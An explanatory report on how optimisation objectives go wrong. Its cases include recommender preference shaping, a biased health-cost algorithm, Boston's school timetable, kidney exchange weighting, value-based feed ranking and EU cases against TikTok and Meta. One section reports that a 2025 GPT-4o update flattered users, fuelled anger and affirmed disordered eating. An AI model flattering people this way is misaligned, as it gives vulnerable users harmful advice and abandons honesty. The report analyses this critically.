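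A recommender can sometimes create a specific preference that the user didn't have before. King (2019), in *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, imagines someone who vaguely wants to be outdoors on a Saturday. A friend suggests water skiing, then half an hour later proposes a hike instead, and the person is a little disappointed. They would have welcomed the hike just as much if the friend had suggested it first. Similarly, a recommender can turn a wish for "something to watch" into a wish for a particular series. When the viewer accepts, the system records a correct prediction. Many recommenders base their suggestions on what similar people chose, and King worries that they will make people more alike while appearing only to have understood them.

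### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose consulting people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms may wish they liked them. A feed that gradually taught them to enjoy mushroom recipes would change their preferences in a way they want. Ashton and Franklin's main objection to the earlier proposal is that it would prevent this by penalising every departure from "natural" tastes.

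They also think it matters how a change comes about. People generally welcome changes they bring about themselves by learning or trying things, and object to changes that somebody else engineers. A recommender that could predict its effects on users might therefore ask them first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show people what it has inferred about their tastes. If it had inferred a taste for 1970s musicals from one odd weekend, the user could correct it, and the system would treat the weekend as an anomaly.

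The proposal to ask users first has several difficulties. It requires a forecast of how a recommendation will change someone, and even in a simulation such forecasts were least accurate for the ranker that changed people most. The change may also come from hundreds of videos, none of which would justify a warning on its own. And people who wish they didn't have a preference do not always want help changing it, since many are happy to keep enjoying things they feel guilty about.

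A recommender might also change the preferences it is supposed to consult. Ashton and Franklin accept that it could first shift people's views about what they ought to like, so that they seem to approve when it changes their tastes. They argue that such views are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, walking past a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. It is not known how easily a feed could shift these views over several years.

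Whether users approve of a change can also depend on when they are asked. If the system asks Alice after it has soothed her worries, she will approve of what it did. If it asks beforehand, she has to judge a state of mind she has never been in, as Bob would with opera. Edelman and colleagues want to separate changes that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by manipulation or outside pressure, but that leaves open which period of reflection counts.

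Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A user might be glad to become more partisan, and say so both before and after the change, but the change would affect neighbours who vote the other way and did not agree to it.

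## Four optimisation systems outside the feed

A system that allocates something scarce, such as nurses' time, convenient school hours or donated kidneys, has a more direct effect than a feed does on people who never agreed to it. Researchers can also often check more easily whether it achieves its purpose, because they can count illnesses and transplants but can only ask viewers whether an evening of videos was worth it.

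### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. They assume these are the patients with the greatest need for care.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind. Its objective was to predict each patient's total medical costs for a year from the previous year's insurance claims. The health system studied automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred the others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

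The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race, and Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less to treat than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulties with transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

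Suppose two patients have the same four conditions, but the White patient's care will cost $12,000 and the Black patient's $10,200. If the cut-off is $11,000, a perfect cost forecast will select only the White patient, so more accurate predictions would not have solved the problem.

Someone who checked the algorithm only against its own objective would have found little wrong with it. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had patients' diagnoses and test results, and knew what the algorithm was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely know about commercial software.

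According to the paper's abstract, remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off for automatic selection with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was forecasting, which would not be available to any algorithm in advance.

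A second experiment is a better guide to what a new objective could achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way, without using race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients that each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
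| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The patients it selected accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so it would have worked less well for a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues consider cost a reasonable target, since the programmes exist partly to save money. However, they cite evidence that such programmes do not reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises. Avoidable costs would therefore have been a better target even for saving money.

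Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients predicted to be sickest at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to include such improvements in a later version. The reduction was measured on existing data, so it does not show how many patients received better care.

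Later research suggests that ignoring race does not always make software fair. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* studied a different risk model, which underestimated Black participants' risks when it left race out. Including race raised the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. One likely reason is that gaps in family history records differed by race. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking health models already in use for bias. A hospital that changed its target could therefore still miss other problems.

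The case is good evidence that changing the objective can greatly reduce a harm without changing the training method. The manufacturer's willingness to help also suggests that the software had not met its makers' standards, which made it easier to agree on the remedy.

### The Boston school timetable

In 2017 Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 a.m., so that each bus could serve several schools. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73% of secondary school students started at 8:00 or earlier, which the American Academy of Pediatrics considers too early for teenagers. A third of elementary school students did not get out until 4:10 p.m. Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular in a survey of thousands of parents and staff, but starting every school then would have made busing far more expensive.

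The district wanted teenagers to start later and young children to finish earlier, without raising transport costs. It worked with a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to balance the start times and make the bus routes more efficient. By the district's figures, the resulting plan would raise the share of secondary students starting after 8:00 from 27% to over 94%, and cut the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Officials expected savings but gave no amount. The Regulatory Review puts the possible savings at up to $15 million a year.

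To achieve this, the plan gave new times to 105 schools, 84% of the total. WBUR (2017) reported that some elementary schools would start as early as 7:15. Seventeen elementary schools faced a change of two hours or more, according to the office of Michelle Wu, then city council president. About 200 opponents went to a school committee meeting, and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. The district abandoned the plan on 22 December, 16 days after the committee approved it. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, wrote that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017).

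The objective was part of the problem. The aims that officials announced covered school hours and transport costs, but not how far each school's start time would move or how much the change would burden families. Wu proposed that no school's start time should change by more than an hour a year, a rule that engineers could have added as a constraint. A school moving from 9:30 to 7:30 would then have spent a year at 8:30, giving parents more time to adjust.

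But the rule would not have changed that school's final schedule. WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* quotes a father who said that his daughter's 2:00 finish would make it very hard for his wife to return to work. Moving to that time in stages would only have postponed the difficulty. After-school care for two children at one local centre cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

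The district had checked the plan for fairness and found no link between the time changes and race or income. Civil rights groups, including the Boston NAACP, replied that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. Both could be right, because the district's test measured how the changes were distributed, but the harm also depended on how easily each family could adapt. If two schools each finish two hours earlier, a parent who can work from home in the afternoon loses much less than one who has to pay for childcare.

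The process was the other part of the problem. The district had asked families which start times they preferred, but parents could not tell from that question that their child's school might finish at 1:55. Officials scheduled ten public meetings about the plan after the committee had approved it, when families had more reason to protest than to offer suggestions. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joi Ito, who was then at MIT, recalls that Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts asked him to sign an article urging policymakers to be more democratic in using algorithms to change public policy.

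Once officials knew that large changes were a serious burden, engineers could have revised the objective to look for a timetable that limited them. But optimisation could not have determined how much weight to give teenagers' sleep compared with a young family's afternoons. The district needed a better process for making that choice, one that even the families who lost out would accept.

The protests do not prove that the plan was worse than the existing timetable. People who stand to lose have more reason to attend a meeting than people who stand to gain, and few of the teenagers who would have slept longer are likely to have signed the petition. Officials had also warned that parents at the same school wanted opposite things, so no timetable could please everyone. By getting the plan abandoned, families avoided its burdens but kept a timetable that, in Chang's words, still contained "institutional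 inequities".

### Public judgements in a kidney exchange

Some people who need a kidney have a willing but medically incompatible donor. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. If Ann's brother can give to Ben, and Ben's wife can give to Ann, both patients can have a transplant. Larger groups can swap in a circle, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to search by hand, so exchanges use matching algorithms.

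A natural objective for a kidney exchange is to arrange as many transplants as possible. This can produce ties, where two solutions help the same number of patients but different people. Many exchanges also give some patients or donors extra weight, but committees often set these weights in an opaque and rather improvised way. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether the public's judgements could provide weights for breaking ties.

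The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The most popular were age, health problems that people can partly control, such as those caused by drinking, and other health problems. Age was probably more popular because the researchers had mentioned it as an example. They then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

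Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs of these patients and chose who should receive a single kidney each time. To turn the 8,092 choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient profile a score, p. The probability that someone will choose profile i over profile j is then:

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A statistical program finds the scores that best fit everyone's choices. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1. The last column of the table shows how often, according to the formula, people would choose each patient over the most popular one.

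| Age | Drinking | Other health problem | Score | Chosen over the top profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 | – |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.236 | 19.1% |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 0.103 | 9.4% |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 | 6.5% |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 0.036 | 3.4% |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.024 | 2.4% |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 0.011 | 1.1% |
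| 70 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.3% |

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores. Then, among the solutions with that many transplants, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never reduces the number of transplants to favour patients with higher scores. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because nobody in the survey had compared, say, two patients of one kind with three of another.

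They tested it in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Both the standard and the adapted algorithms matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched about that share of every profile, while the adapted one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile.

Almost all of the change affected pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Patients with type O can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, and donors with type AB can give only to a type AB patient. Other pairs had a good chance of being matched whatever their scores, so the patients who lost most were those with low scores in the hard-to-match pairs.

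The sizes of the scores made very little difference. The researchers replaced them with almost equal weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and got nearly the same matches. When the choice is between two patients, the one with the higher weight is chosen, however small the difference. The sizes can matter when the choice is between groups. The top and bottom profiles together outweigh the second and third by 1.003 to 0.339 on the survey scores, but total slightly less on the nearly equal weights, 1.993 to 1.997. Such reversals evidently had little effect in the simulations, so the survey affected the matches mainly through the order in which it ranked patients.

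This partly answers the objection that the scores measure agreement, not moral importance. If four out of five people would choose one patient over another, saving the first is not necessarily four times as important. A system that uses only the order of the scores is less affected by mistaking agreement for importance. But the order still hides disagreement, because a patient can rank lower even if a large minority would put them first. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) later reused the survey data to study how an exchange might handle such disagreement.

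It is also doubtful that the respondents were the right people to ask, or that they had enough time and information. They took seven minutes on average to make 28 choices, or about 15 seconds each, and had no expert advice on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The survey described the waiting list for kidneys, but the researchers applied the answers to exchanges between living donors, where each patient brings someone willing to donate. Respondents who said a heavy drinker should wait may have been expressing blame more than a view about who would benefit.

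Freedman and colleagues left out race, which most people in their first survey had not considered an acceptable basis for priority, but they acknowledge that subtler prejudice could remain. The health-care algorithm also left out race and was still biased. If heavy drinking were more common in one group than another, a rule about drinking would affect that group more. Averaging more people's judgements would not fix a prejudice that most of them shared.

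But excluding public judgements would not make the choice neutral, because the standard algorithm breaks ties according to software details, and a committee's weights also reflect somebody's values. Freedman and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights for real patients. They say a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Their simulation is still useful because it showed who would gain and lose before anyone's treatment depended on the result.

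### A ChatGPT update that flattered users

ChatGPT is a general system, since people use it for anything from programming to personal advice. But OpenAI trains it partly on narrow measures. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted ChatGPT's default personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful of different values and experience". In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot too eager to please.

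OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains model updates partly by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An added signal can weaken the others even if nobody changes them. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a quarter as much as the main signal, the honest reply totals 0.925 and the flattering one 0.825. If both count equally, the honest reply totals 1.3 and the flattering one 1.5. Training would then make flattery more likely, although the main signal still scores the honest reply 0.2 higher.

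OpenAI thinks something similar happened. It says its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it provided them.

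Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its standard tests generally looked good, although none of those used to approve releases measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial measured whether users liked the model, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery that users liked.

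The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that it would test for flattery before future releases, and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even if the measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, as YouTube did when it began surveying viewers.

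It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI's account of its own mistake, which it called an early assessment, also mentioned changes to the use of memory and of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and the company did not say how much each contributed. Still, the case suggests that general ability does not protect a system from the effects of optimising a narrow measure. It may make the consequences broader, because a chatbot that overvalues approval can give bad advice on any subject a user raises, while a ranker that overvalues clicks can only put the wrong videos first.

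### Faults in the measure and faults in who was heard

The table gives the main failure in each case and how people discovered it.

| System | Main failure | How people discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | Proxy: costs understated Black patients' needs | Outside researchers compared scores with health records |
| Boston timetable | Omitted people: the plan left out the burden on families | Families saw their schools' new times |
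| Kidney exchange | Neither, since nobody used the weights on real patients | The designers' simulations showed who would lose |
| GPT-4o update | Proxy: users' approval was a poor guide to good answers | Users and staff noticed after the launch |

One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to ask whether better measurement would have been enough. Better measurement would have removed most of the measured bias in the health-care algorithm, even if nobody had consulted patients. In Boston, a more accurate forecast of bus costs would not have helped a parent who had to work until five. The kidney exchange could fail in the same way as the Boston timetable if a hospital adopted the weights unchanged, because the surveys were not designed to include the patients, donors and surgeons whom the results would affect.

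OpenAI's case also counts against a simple rule that operators should ask people what they think. OpenAI had constantly asked users to rate individual replies, and those ratings helped cause the problem. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about a reply at that moment, but someone who has just received encouragement for a bad business plan may not regret it for months.

How quickly people can correct a failure depends partly on whether those affected can see it. Boston's parents could compare two times on a list, and stopped the plan before it took effect. A patient who fell just below the health algorithm's cut-off had no such list, and would have had no reason to suspect that the place had gone to a healthier person with higher medical bills.

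## Changing the objective of a system already in use

The makers of the health-care algorithm could reduce its measured bias by changing what it predicted, because patients' records already listed their illnesses. But a feed's logs do not record whether a post was honest or kind. An operator that wants to rank posts by these qualities has to create the data first, then fit it into a system its engineers have tuned for engagement.

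### Values engineering

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) examines cases in which companies modified large recommenders to serve values such as diversity, well-being and factual accuracy. In the usual practice, which the paper calls *values engineering*, people label examples according to a value, and engineers use the labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories.

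The work starts when a company notices a bad outcome and defines a category for it, such as "clickbait" for items that attract clicks by misrepresenting what they contain. Once people have labelled enough examples, the classifier can predict the label for everything else. Engineers may add the amount of clickbait to the ranker's training objective, or track it across the whole feed and favour updates that reduce it. They can also change the order of items just before users see them. The simplest way to do that is to subtract a penalty from each item's score:

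new score = old score − λ × P(clickbait)

P(clickbait) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an item is clickbait, and the operator chooses λ. Suppose a misleading headline has an old score of 0.50 and a 90% probability of being clickbait, while an honest one has a score of 0.40 and a 10% probability. The misleading headline still ranks higher when λ is 0.1, with a score of 0.41 against 0.39, but the honest one ranks higher when λ is 0.2, with 0.38 against 0.32. The data cannot determine λ, just as they cannot determine the weights in X's formula.

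Companies first tried to deal with clickbait without human-labelled examples. Yahoo and Facebook measured how long people stayed on a page before returning to their recommendations, and Facebook also compared a post's clicks with its shares. These measures can misjudge honest items, such as an article about an embarrassing illness, which may get many clicks and almost no shares. Flipboard and Facebook later trained classifiers on human-labelled examples. According to Stray and colleagues, recommenders with these classifiers worked better than those that used only hand-designed measures, because they drew on more human feedback and had a more flexible model.

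Clickbait is a fairly easy case because hardly anyone defends it. Toxicity is harder because classifiers can misread remarks in ways that are biased by race and gender. Twitter tested a "toxicity" classifier as part of a measure of healthy conversation, and the New York Times used the same model to sort comments before its staff reviewed them. False news is harder still because checking a video may require finding somebody who was there. Platforms' systems therefore mostly look for websites, users and near-copies of items that people have already identified as unreliable.

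Engineers also need to define the qualities they want more of. Spotify has called a playlist "fair" if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity. Software can check this easily, but a playlist of nineteen hits and one song by an unknown singer might meet this definition, and the singer might not think it fair. The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues gives a longer example, following the process of increasing the political diversity of articles in a working news recommender.

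The 2021 paper describes several limits of values engineering. Companies deal with one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and the research, labelling and training can take months or years. Solving one problem may create another that is harder to measure, as when optimising for time spent instead of clicks reduces clickbait but increases addiction. Designers have seldom involved users or anyone else. They are most likely to notice problems that affect them and their friends, and their own moral views influence what counts as a problem.

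Another limit is that companies tend to measure success by how much of a category remains in the feed. Three years after Facebook changed its metric in 2018, it had published nothing about whether users' well-being had improved. A classifier that assesses one item at a time is also poorly suited to harms that come from repetition. Someone may find one video about loneliness comforting but be worse off after watching two hundred.

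Stray and colleagues suggest asking people for more considered judgements, for example by showing them a summary of what they watched in the past month and asking how well it matched their goals. They also suggest giving users direct control over which values a feed promotes, and researchers have since built a version of such a control.

### Ranking a feed by nineteen values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people re-rank their X feeds by the values that posts express. They took the values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which has been tested in many countries. Its current version arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, have similar motivations, while values on opposite sides, such as tradition and independent thought, tend to conflict. The researchers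 chose the theory because its short list covers a wide range of motives and it describes how those motives compete.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o first labels each post. It receives the text, any images and links, definitions of the 19 values and two examples that the researchers labelled by hand. It scores each value with a whole number from 0 to 6, where 6 means that the post strongly expresses the value. A score of 0 means that the value is absent or that the post contradicts it, so a post attacking tradition gets the same score for tradition as a post unrelated to it.

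The user then gives each value a weight, w, between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). If vᵢₖ is the label of post i for value k, the post's score is:

scoreᵢ = w₁vᵢ₁ + w₂vᵢ₂ + … + w₁₉vᵢ₁₉

Posts appear from highest score to lowest, and tied posts stay in X's order. The formula has the same form as X's, but uses labels for values instead of predicted likes and replies.

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and reputation to −1, and leaves the other values at 0. The labels below are invented.

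| Post | Caring | Achievement | Reputation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour organises meals for a sick friend | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A colleague announces a promotion | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| A council closes a road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A celebrity lists their awards | 0 | 4 | 6 | −4 |

The colleague's post stays in the feed because the user likes to hear of achievements, though it loses three points for boastfulness. Adding up the values keeps the ranking easy to follow, but users cannot set conditions, such as asking to see caring and public safety together, and only in political posts. A post that weakly expresses six favoured values can also outrank one that strongly expresses a single value.

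The re-ranking is also limited to posts that X's algorithm has already selected for the user, even though it ignores X's engagement scores. If none of those posts are about humility, a user who wants more humility will not get it. A platform that adopted the method could apply it earlier, when choosing from all its posts, which would probably change the feed much more.

### Whether people recognise the result

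The first experiment tested whether people could tell that a feed had been ranked by a particular value. In March 2025 the researchers recruited American X users, and 141 provided usable results. A browser extension collected posts from each person's feed, and a 57-item questionnaire identified the values that mattered most to them. Participants then saw two feeds side by side, both drawn from the same roughly 270 posts. One showed the top 20 posts for one of their most important values, and the other showed the top 20 in X's order. Participants chose the feed they thought had more content reflecting that value. They did this four times with different values.

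Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of the 564 trials, where guessing would give 50%. Of the participants, 36.8% got all four answers right, compared with about 6% if everyone had guessed. They identified feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, but did no better than chance with interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting or harming other people. Feeds ranked by pleasure and novelty were also fairly hard to identify, possibly because X's feed already contained a lot of both, so ranking by them changed less.

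In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The researchers randomly assigned each person a limit of one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. They adjusted the sliders until they were happy with a practice feed. They then saw four new comparisons between a feed ranked by their own settings and one in X's order, and had to pick out their own.

People who had moved exactly one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who had moved more than one. If a share k of answers come from recognising the feed and the rest are guesses, the proportion of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/2. On that assumption, about 45% of the answers from people who had moved one slider came from recognition, compared with 23% for those who had moved more than one.

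The evidence for the fall is weaker than the percentages suggest. The main analysis tested for a steady decline with each extra slider and found no statistically significant one (p = 0.14). The comparison between one slider and several was significant (p = 0.02), but it was an exploratory test, run after the researchers noticed the drop in the data. Recognition did not get significantly worse beyond the second slider, so if the drop is real, a designer would gain little by offering three sliders instead of ten. Some participants who could move only a few sliders complained that they had to leave out values they cared about, while some who could move all 19 felt overwhelmed.

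The team also compared 188 re-ranked feeds, from the 47 people who could move every slider, with X's order. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are. For every possible pair of posts, an analyst checks whether both rankings put the same post first:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose X ranks four posts A, B, C, D and the user's settings give B, A, D, C. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and reversed ones −1. The average τ across the 188 feeds was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

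Jahanbakhsh and colleagues go too far in concluding that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see. Their formula leaves out engagement, so a tau near zero is roughly what we should expect unless posts that express favoured values also happen to be engaging. A random shuffle, which does not reflect users' values, would also have an average tau of zero. The recognition tests are better evidence that the sliders had a meaningful effect, especially since the team got similar results when it compared value-ranked feeds with shuffled ones.

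The changes in content also look sensible. The settings people chose correlated moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). These settings increased the presence of values concerned with other people's welfare more than values concerned with personal success, by 4.47 against 1.27 on a scale where the largest possible change was 42.4. In X's own order, pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values. The researchers attribute this to optimising for engagement, but they did not measure how common those values were among posts that X had not selected, so the reason may instead be that people post a lot about enjoying themselves.

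In the comparisons, participants tried to identify which feed matched a value or their settings, and earned a bonus for getting all four right, so their answers did not reveal which feed they would rather read. Someone who correctly identified the feed with more humility in it may have found it dull. Each person took part in a single session, so the results cannot show whether people would keep using such a feed, feel better for it or treat anyone differently. The researchers acknowledge that a longer study is needed, and raise the possibility that X's own algorithm would learn from what people clicked on in their value-ranked feeds.

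Giving users control also does not protect other people. A user could set the weight on tolerance to −1 and see fewer posts that express it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far each person's feed can depart from the rest of the population's, so that people cannot shut out opposing values completely. They also warn that a platform or government could use the same method to impose values on everyone. It would use the same formula but choose the weights itself instead of leaving them to users.

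### Disagreement about what a post expresses

All of this depends on GPT-4o's labels, which the researchers checked using 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's labels differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale. Individual people differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07 points, so the model seemed to do slightly better than a person.

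The findings in *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) are less reassuring. In the study, 1,079 Americans gave 32,370 sets of ratings on 5,211 posts, and they often disagreed about which values a post expressed. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition. But they disagreed about humility, since some took the post as a reminder to be humble in judging others. An unmodified language model agreed with people less than they agreed with one another.

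The two results are compatible because an average can describe a view that nobody holds. Suppose six people rate a post for humility, and three give it 0 and three give it 6, for an average of 3. A model that answers 3 has no error by the first test, while each person differs from the average of the other five by 3.6. The model appears to outperform everyone, even though its answer is three points away from each person's rating.

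Epstein and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict how each person would label a post, using a few of that person's own ratings. People agreed with its predictions more than they agreed with other people, and the rank correlation was 66% higher. Because this is a relative increase, plenty of disagreement could remain. For example, a low correlation of 0.30 would rise to about 0.50.

Personal labels would make the sliders more faithful to each user, but would have some drawbacks for everyone else. A user who sees mocking their opponents as defending equality would get more mockery by asking for equality. Outsiders would also find it harder to check what the feed was promoting, because "equality" would mean something slightly different for each user. An operator that wants to protect people who appear in posts or read them unwillingly would still need some definitions that do not depend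 on the user.

### Effects on people and on engagement

Other researchers have measured how changes in ranking affect people. They generally chose one harm and built the ranking around it, as in values engineering. Piccardi and co-authors' re-ranking of partisan hostility and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge both had small effects on polarisation. Both teams altered live feeds without the platforms' help, which is good evidence that an operator could change such a feed without rebuilding it.

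These changes appear to reduce engagement only modestly so far. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time on the platforms changed by only seconds a day, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier work in which ranking posts with anti-democratic attitudes lower had no measurable effect on engagement. But small experiments can easily miss a loss of half a per cent, which would matter to a large advertising company. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect platforms to adopt value-based ranking only alongside engagement, and note that companies often decide which changes to launch based on engagement.

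A company could therefore know how to improve its feed and still choose not to, so regulators now apply some of the pressure to change objectives.

### The European cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommenders, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026 that concern recommenders. Some cover ranking more than others.

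| Date | Platform | Features the findings cover | Role of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications | One part of an "addictive design" |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications | One part of an "addictive design" |
| 6 November | TikTok | None; officials treated these as a separate issue | The main subject |

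The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Autoplay determines whether another video starts without the user choosing it, and ranking determines which video it is. If TikTok turned off autoplay, the feed could still offer a teenager one video after another about losing weight. Changing the ranking instead might make the videos more varied, but the teenager might still watch them until three in the morning.

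The February case was mostly about how much time people spend on TikTok. The European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that constant new content encourages people to keep scrolling on "autopilot". It accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and said that users could too easily dismiss its time-management tools. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender, but the public summary does not specify how the recommender should change.

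The July findings were similar. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) states that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and that its existing safeguards had failed. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". An engineer could turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default in an afternoon. Changing the recommender would be much harder to do or check, because the request does not specify what should replace engagement or how much of it may remain.

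### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The November case deals more directly with the ranking itself. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called it EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. A rabbit hole here is a narrowing stream of similar videos that results from a user's earlier behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

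Investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including the "what I eat in a day" genre. They considered these harmless on their own but damaging in long sequences, particularly for young and vulnerable people. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents and data from the company. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, but this makes the results harder for independent researchers to check. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence.

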